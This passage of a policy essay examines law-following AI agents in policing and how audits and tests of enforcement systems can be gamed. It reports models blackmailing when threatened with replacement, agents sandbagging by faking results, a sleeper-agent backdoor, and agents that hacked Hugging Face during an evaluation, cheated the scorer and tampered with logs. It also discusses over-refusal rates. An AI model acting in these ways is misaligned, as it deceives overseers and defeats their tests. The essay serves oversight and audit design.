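*Law-Following AI* provides for refusal and for consulting a lawyer. Step 4 adds a report, because without one the detective could reword the order until the agent complied. Flock's filter on plate searches had this weakness because it kept no record of the searches it blocked. The duty to report should cover only officials' orders. An agent that also reported citizens' offences would be a surveillance tool, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an autocracy could use law-following agents to report dissidents.

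Step 3 also keeps a person in the process who can refuse and has a career to lose. The prosecutor may be careless or too friendly with the police, but a court can later ask why they approved the search. The database should still require a court's digital signature or a recorded emergency approval, because the detective may be able to log in without using the agent.

### What tests have measured

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often agents break EU law when the user asks for nothing illegal. It used 60 written requests, expanded to 600 by automatic rewording, that covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. To take an invented example, an agent sending a newsletter could include or leave out customers who never agreed to receive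 it.

The researchers ran each request ten times on seven models and compared the agent's first actions with a list of what the law allowed. The legality rate is the share of runs in which the agent did nothing unlawful:

| Model | Legality rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
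| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

The intervals are wide, so the ranking means little. Among the three Qwen models, the smallest did best. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant law, with instructions to comply, made almost no difference. That is a problem for a proposal that depends on agents reading the law, although much stronger models have since replaced all seven.

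A more basic limit of the benchmark is that it gave agents no credit for refusing, because the researchers discarded any run in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs counted. The test also stopped after the agent's first response, before the agent could ask a question or notice a mistake.

Models do much better when the request is openly illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) reports a study in which researchers gave eight models 322 undisguised requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90%, and the best refused over 98%.

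Neither test covers an order like the detective's, which sounds like routine police work and is unlawful only because the file contains no warrant. A useful benchmark would pair each such order with an otherwise identical one backed by a valid warrant, and count both the unlawful searches the agent carries out and the lawful ones it refuses.

Wrongful refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose officers give an agent 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and it refuses 98% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones:

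| | Orders | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 100 | 98 |
| Lawful | 9,900 | 198 |

Two out of three refusals would be mistakes, so officers would soon treat a refusal as a fault to work around. Refusals have already been a problem for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency used a commercial version of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, that refused some of its prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem once it learned of it.

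### Refusing openly

An agent can also fail to carry out an order without telling anyone. Lichkovski and colleagues cite research in which advanced models deliberately did worse on benchmarks than they could have.

In policing, an agent that pretends to comply but gives a false result could do more harm than one that obeys or openly refuses. Suppose a detective lawfully asks an agent to check plate records that would show a suspect was in another city. If the agent has doubts about plate readers and returns "no records found", the suspect loses the evidence that would have cleared him, and nobody knows that the agent made a decision. If the agent refuses openly, the detective can challenge the refusal, search by hand or ask a lawyer. A compliance test should therefore also check how well the agent does the work it agrees to do.

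### Whose reading of the law?

The law is often disputed, and an agent has to act on somebody's interpretation of it. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Suppose that office decides that police need no warrant for a new kind of data, but most judges would probably disagree. An agent that predicts court rulings would refuse to search the data without a warrant, while one that follows the official opinion would run the search. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require agents to refuse. As a compromise, agents could follow the official opinion unless a court has rejected it, and log every search that depends on it so that a court can review the searches.

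Relying on courts concentrates power in judges instead, since one trial judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges picked at random from around the country.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties that scholars raised. Designers would have to choose whether an agent follows a statute's literal words or its purpose. Strict compliance would also bring back the problems of full enforcement, as with speed limits. Some participants worried that imposing legal duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

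Another objection is that the agent gets only the detective's account of the case, because the phone's owner doesn't know about the request. A judge considering a warrant application has the same problem, which is one reason the law provides for notice and a hearing afterward. A detective can contest a wrongful refusal at once, but the phone's owner can't contest a wrongful search until they learn about it. So the agent's decision to go ahead should never count as proof, in a later hearing, that the search was lawful.

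### Compliance that may be only for show

Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but doubts that developers can make agents keep to them. Laws may be more legitimate limits than a company's own values, but that does not make it easier to train a model to respect them. Anthropic researchers put 16 leading models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every major developer sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly reduced this behavior. Hernandez Delgado calls the danger "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during a test but stops when supervision weakens.

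An agent could also follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. If California's sharing law forbids an agent to give plate data to a federal agency, the agent might look for an intermediary that can lawfully receive the data and pass it on. Preventing this requires judging what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that such judgements bring back the disputes about values that law-following was supposed to avoid.

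O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee. To address this, Hernandez Delgado proposes treating approval as a licence that regulators can withdraw, with new tests whenever the agent gets new tools or more autonomy, and monitoring while it works. Governments similarly expect most people to obey the law but still employ police and auditors. A licence of this kind seems a better basis for government use than a single test, though it relies less on the agent's own refusal than the original proposal does.

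### Anthropic and the Defense Department

If the company that makes an agent decides what the agent refuses, the company could override an elected government. This objection was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department used a version of Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and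 that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had acted under two different statutes, and the results conflict:

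- On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it due process by giving it no hearing first, and had gone beyond the first statute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarise the majority's reasoning: weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and he had stayed within the statute and the Constitution.

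The Washington judges split two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

The America First Policy Institute supported the government in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The California court also said the department was free to choose its supplier, but objected to the wider penalties.

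Law-following AI would settle only part of this dispute. An agent that obeyed only existing law would carry out any mass surveillance the law allows, which Anthropic's limit was meant to prevent. But a contract for "all lawful uses" does not specify who checks that a use is lawful, and a law-following agent would do some of that checking. If Congress wrote limits on AI surveillance into law, elected officials would have set them, and they would bind the government whichever supplier it used. A limit in one company's contract lasts only until the government finds a supplier without it, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from.

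## Testing whether the limits hold when someone tries to evade them

Anthropic had no reliable way of telling whether the Defense Department kept to the two limits on its use of Claude, and most people affected by an enforcement system know even less. Testing can fill the gap, but an ordinary test assumes that nobody is trying to beat it. The right test depends on who might be trying:

| Who might defeat the limit | How | A test that could expose it |
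|---|---|---|
| A user who misstates a purpose | Picks "stolen vehicle" to look up a former partner | Log analysis, with a random sample of searches checked against case files |
| An agency that wants the result | Lets an outsider search through its account, or skips the human review | Planted requests that ought to be refused, and observers in the field |
| A vendor that wants to pass its audit | Gives the auditor better answers than it gives everyone else | Test accounts that look ordinary, and audit questions hidden among many others |
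| A target who wants to avoid detection | Hides their face or copies someone else's number plate | Laboratory tests with volunteers who try to evade the system |
| A model that behaves differently under test | Recognises the test, or tricks the scoring software | Planted orders among real work, and logs that the model cannot change |

### Reading the logs

Log analysis searches the records of what users did for entries that break the rules. EFF obtained audit logs from Flock's plate reader network for June 2024 to October 2025 and looked for "roma" and a slur against Romani people in the reasons officers gave for their searches. It found hundreds of searches using these terms by more than 80 agencies, many with no mention of a crime. Three searches by a sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, covered 1,233 networks. No department whose cameras were searched seems to have objected.

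The agencies' replies show that logs are hard to interpret. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said that their roughly two dozen searches all belonged to one fraud investigation, but agreed that the wording was inappropriate. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended its more than 150 searches by saying that detectives must use the terms already attached to a case. One agency explained that the word was somebody's name, and EFF took it off the list. EFF also left out most searches for "Romanian" and "traveler", so its count may well be too low.

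A police representative in Irvine, California, suggested that officers could "use a case number or use a different term". If they did, the same searches could continue and the next analysis would miss them. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat EFF's analysis. If Flock removed written reasons from camera owners' logs, as its email to customers said, those logs no longer contain the words EFF looked for.

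Behaviour, such as repeated searches for one plate, is harder to disguise than wording. The results of searches can also reveal a problem. EFF cites data from Oak Park, Illinois, where 84% of the drivers stopped in Flock-related traffic incidents were Black, compared with 19% of residents. This disparity is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias by itself, because many of the drivers may have lived elsewhere. To test for bias, an analyst would need to know who drove past the cameras.

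### How much a clean sample proves

An auditor with access to case files can pick searches at random and check whether each had a lawful purpose. Suppose the auditor checks *n* searches and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all searches is unlawful, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

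The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests with no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%.

In San Francisco, police found 299 unlawful searches among about six million. If an auditor had checked a random sample of 300 and found no violations, the true rate could still have been as high as 1%, or 60,000 unlawful searches. A sample that size would have had only a 1.5% chance of including even one of the 299, and the auditor would have needed about 60,000 files for a 95% chance. Searching the whole log for something suspicious, such as queries run at night for outside agencies, is a much better way to find rare violations, but it gives no upper bound on the number missed.

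The 3/n rule assumes that a violation always shows up when someone tests for it. If it shows up only with probability *d*, the bound becomes 3/(n × d):

| Chance that a test exposes a violation | Example | Upper bound after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The auditor checks whether records are past their deletion date | 1% |
| 50% | The system recognises half the tests and behaves well in those | 2% |
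| 10% | The auditor spots one false purpose in ten | 10% |
| 0% | The agency picks the files and leaves out every unlawful search | No bound |

An agency that picks the files can supply 300 lawful ones whatever its violation rate, and another 3,000 picked the same way would add no evidence. The tests also have to be independent. If software refuses a search from a Texas account once, it will probably refuse the same search 300 times, so 300 refusals provide little more evidence than one.

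### Planted requests

A tester can plant a request that the system ought to refuse, then check whether the system refuses it and whether anyone notices. This can test cases that log analysis can't, because log analysis only covers requests somebody made. On a California plate reader network, the tester could search from an out-of-state account or with an expired warrant. Each attempt should produce a refusal and a log entry. The tester can search for their own car so nobody else loses privacy.

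Such tests can reveal failures that would not be apparent from written procedures. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a 96% failure rate for the checkpoints.

A tester who selects "stolen vehicle" for a car that nobody stole will almost certainly get results. The test is useful mainly for checking whether a supervisor later asks about the case, so planted requests can test oversight as well as software.

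The tester should mix lawful requests in with the unlawful ones, as in a benchmark for AI agents. The staff must not know when the test will take place, but someone senior has to approve it so that the testers don't get arrested and the test doesn't delay the response to a real emergency.

### In the laboratory and on the street

A laboratory test of face recognition uses volunteers whose identities the testers know. It measures the hit rate and false alert rate at particular settings, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test of London's software. But the volunteers usually behave like ordinary passers-by, while a wanted person may look down or wear a cap. Suppose the software recognizes 90% of people who walk normally and 40% of those who hide their faces. If half of the wanted people hide, the real hit rate is 65%. Testers can measure the effect of hiding by asking some volunteers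 to avoid detection. Plate readers need a similar test for copied plates, which can lead the police to an innocent owner.

A vendor could also supply a system that performs well only in the laboratory. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A laboratory can reduce the risk by testing software copied from a machine in daily use, but only a test in real conditions can catch software that detects when it is in a laboratory.

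Even an honest laboratory result leaves out the officers. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied them in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They attended six of the trial's ten deployments and watched officers both in the control room and on the street. The system produced 42 matches that they could assess:

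- Officers rejected 16 after looking at the pictures.
- Four people disappeared into the crowd before officers reached them.
- Officers stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Only eight of the 42 matches (19%) were verifiably correct. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly have been from 10% to 33%. The police preferred an error rate of about one in 1,000, calculated by dividing false alerts by all the faces scanned. Both figures could be right, since the total number of faces scanned includes thousands of people whom the system correctly ignored.

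London's software is far more accurate now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the study's findings about people are less dated. Officers had already checked the 22 matches they acted on, and most were still wrong. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should intervene when the system flagged someone, which no accuracy test could have shown. Their method has its own bias, because officers who know researchers are watching will probably take more care than usual.

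### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation separately as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

The second-round results, published in late 2025, look contradictory. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which uses figures from the audit firm KPMG, reports that 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only two did not. But only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier.

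This happens because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. According to Google's summary of its audit, the auditor found that five services had met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. That is about 70 obligations per service. If a service had an independent 6% chance of failing each obligation, it would have about a 99% chance of receiving a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for comparing platforms, so readers need the individual conclusions.

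Those conclusions sometimes rest on little evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule it examines forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Meta's auditor took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age users had entered. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had validated how the platform identifies minors, but gave no method or accuracy figure.

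TikTok's auditor was more candid about a different rule, which gives users control over recommendations. It said it lacked the evidence to tell whether the controls had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason not to admit what they couldn't verify.

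A platform can also change its auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that the company had broken some of its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO. BDO followed an industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That is a reason for caution, but it means an audit can give no conclusion on the obligations the regulator suspects a platform has violated.

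The third round was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site. The company argued that verification would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

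### Test accounts, and a test that Meta saw coming

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to rely less on documents and more on test accounts, which imitate users and record how the platform responds. To check the rule on advertising to minors, an auditor could open a few dozen accounts with a stated age of 15. Half would watch football videos and the other half make-up videos. If the advertisements differed more between the halves than within them, the platform would probably be using viewing habits to choose them.

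This kind of test can catch a false explanation. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. For 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

Small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the results of a test with simulated users. A platform may also recognise the automated accounts and treat them differently. The auditor sees only what the platform shows these accounts, so the test can't show how often moderators wrongly remove other people's posts.

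Meta has already adapted its behaviour to a test it could observe. In 2024 Japanese regulators were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and checked on them by searching Meta's public Ad Library. A Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes Meta's response:

1. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements.
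2. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent.
3. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none in the last four days of the effort.

According to one document, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Japan did not introduce the identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared, and Meta used the tactic in other countries too. A Meta spokesman replied that the tactic was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library.

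He has a point, because the users who would have seen those scams were better off. But a search for the keywords no longer gave a fair picture of the other advertisements. The regulators could have kept their keywords secret and changed them often, or asked a random group of users to share the advertisements they saw.

### Audits that are harder to game

Computer scientists have studied how much an audited company can cheat without being caught. Suppose a border agency buys software that selects travellers for extra questions, and a rule allows the selection rates for two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. An auditor sends the vendor 400 invented travellers, 200 from each group. The software selects 30 from group A (15%) and 18 from group B (9%), so the gap is six points and the vendor should fail. If the vendor changes two of the answers for group A from "select" to "ignore",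 the gap falls to five points and the vendor passes.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule:

answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In the example this is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The smaller the minority group in the sample, the easier the cheating.

One defence is to make the vendor publish a hash of its model before it sees the audit questions. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the answers came from that model, so the vendor cannot adjust them during the audit. The vendor could still install a different model on the agency's computers, unless it must also supply such proofs for real decisions.

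*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a company that switches models after an audit. If the new model gives the same answers to the audit questions, the auditor's records would not reveal the change. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the auditor's estimate would stay accurate whichever of these models the company chose.

Asking about randomly chosen travellers doesn't guarantee this. Suppose group A has 200 possible travellers. The auditor asks about a random 100, and the software selects 10 of them, so the estimated selection rate is 10%. A flexible new model could repeat those 100 answers and select everyone else, which would raise the group's actual rate to 55%.

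The auditor can do better by choosing questions that leave the vendor little room to change the software later. If the auditor knows that the software selects everyone above some cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1,000, ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. The auditor asks about someone with a score of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until only one cut-off fits. Any later change to the cut-off would contradict one of the answers.

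Real models are rarely so simple. Yan and Zhang's best method would take far too much computation, so they also designed a more practical one. Both depend on knowing what family of models the company uses, and a large neural network can match almost any list of answers while behaving differently on other inputs. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) adds that manipulation-proof auditing was still an open problem for other measures, such as whether a system collects more data than it needs, which is a common complaint about police databases.

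Godinot and colleagues take a different approach and hide the questions:

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on a large set of cases, say 2,000.
2. The vendor answers all of them and commits to its answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks 400 at random and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from a database's owner which entries someone has read.
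4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

Since the vendor doesn't know which 400 will count, it has to falsify answers across the whole set. The auditor also includes a few planted cases whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the vendor changes a share *s* of its answers, there are *k* planted cases, and the vendor fails to recognise each one with probability *q*, then

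chance of catching the vendor = 1 − (1 − q × s)^k

By a rough calculation for the border software, a vendor that wanted a 95% chance of passing would have to change about 55 of the 2,000 answers. With *q* at 0.8, the comparison looks like this:

| | Vendor knows the 400 questions | The 400 are hidden among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it changes | 2 of 400 | About 55 of 2,000 |
| Chance that 5 planted cases expose it | 2% | About 11% |
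| Chance that 50 planted cases expose it | 18% | About 67% |

Hiding the questions helps a great deal, but only when there are also many planted cases. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments on lending, criminal risk scores and hate speech, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the hate speech data, where the smallest group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 planted cases. This is a serious weakness because audits are often meant to protect small minorities.

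Planting cases is also harder in police software than on a public website, since an auditor can't sign up as a customer. The best source of cases would be decisions the agency has already made and logged. An auditor who knows the field well can also look for implausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies this method, which depends on the company not knowing what the auditor expects.

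### Agents that recognise or game a test

An AI agent may pass a test by behaving differently than it would in use, even if its maker is honest. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. A tester who mentioned only 2023 would have approved the models.

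Those researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, but agents can also game a test without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

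An agent that did this in a legality test could get a high score without being law-abiding. A police department that uses such an agent should therefore store the logs where the agent can't alter them, and have someone check a sample of its real work. The department can also plant unlawful orders among the ordinary ones. If the agent recognises nine out of ten of these and behaves well whenever it does, then only about 30 of 300 correct refusals show how it treats orders it believes are real. Those 30 are still consistent with it obeying up to 10% of real unlawful orders, and this figure is itself a guess because nobody knows the true recognition rate.

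### Who may test

A tester needs enough access to find a violation, enough independence to report it, and somebody with the power to stop it. Few have all of these:

| Tester | Access | Independence | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Logs that it managed to obtain | Independent of the police and of Flock | None |
| Auditors under Article 37 | The platform's data, premises and staff | The platform chooses and pays them | None, but the European Commission receives their report |
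| Wijk and colleagues | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Outsiders whom OpenAI had asked to investigate | None |
| European Commission | Can demand information from platforms | Independent of the platforms | Can order changes and impose fines |

Outside investigators often get access only under certain conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about that week, but they couldn't check whether agents had behaved similarly in June. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent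 researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Independence depends mainly on who hires the tester. X could replace FTI because the law lets a platform choose its auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating the audit firms or funding public auditors as alternatives. A regulator could also pick the firm and bill the platform, which would cost taxpayers nothing and remove the auditor's incentive to please the platform.

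A good audit may change very little if no one has the power to act on it. FTI has found the same failing at Pornhub twice. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its advertising transparency and verification badges. But the Commission was still investigating whether X had met its systemic risk duties, which FTI had reported on a year earlier.

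Police systems need a faster response, because an unlawful search takes seconds and an arrest can follow the same day. An outside auditor could be able to suspend one user's account, or one agency's access to a network, as soon as a test or log shows a clear violation. The auditor should leave the rest of the system running, because a mistaken suspension could delay the search for a missing child. The suspended officer or agency should get the reasons immediately and a quick appeal.
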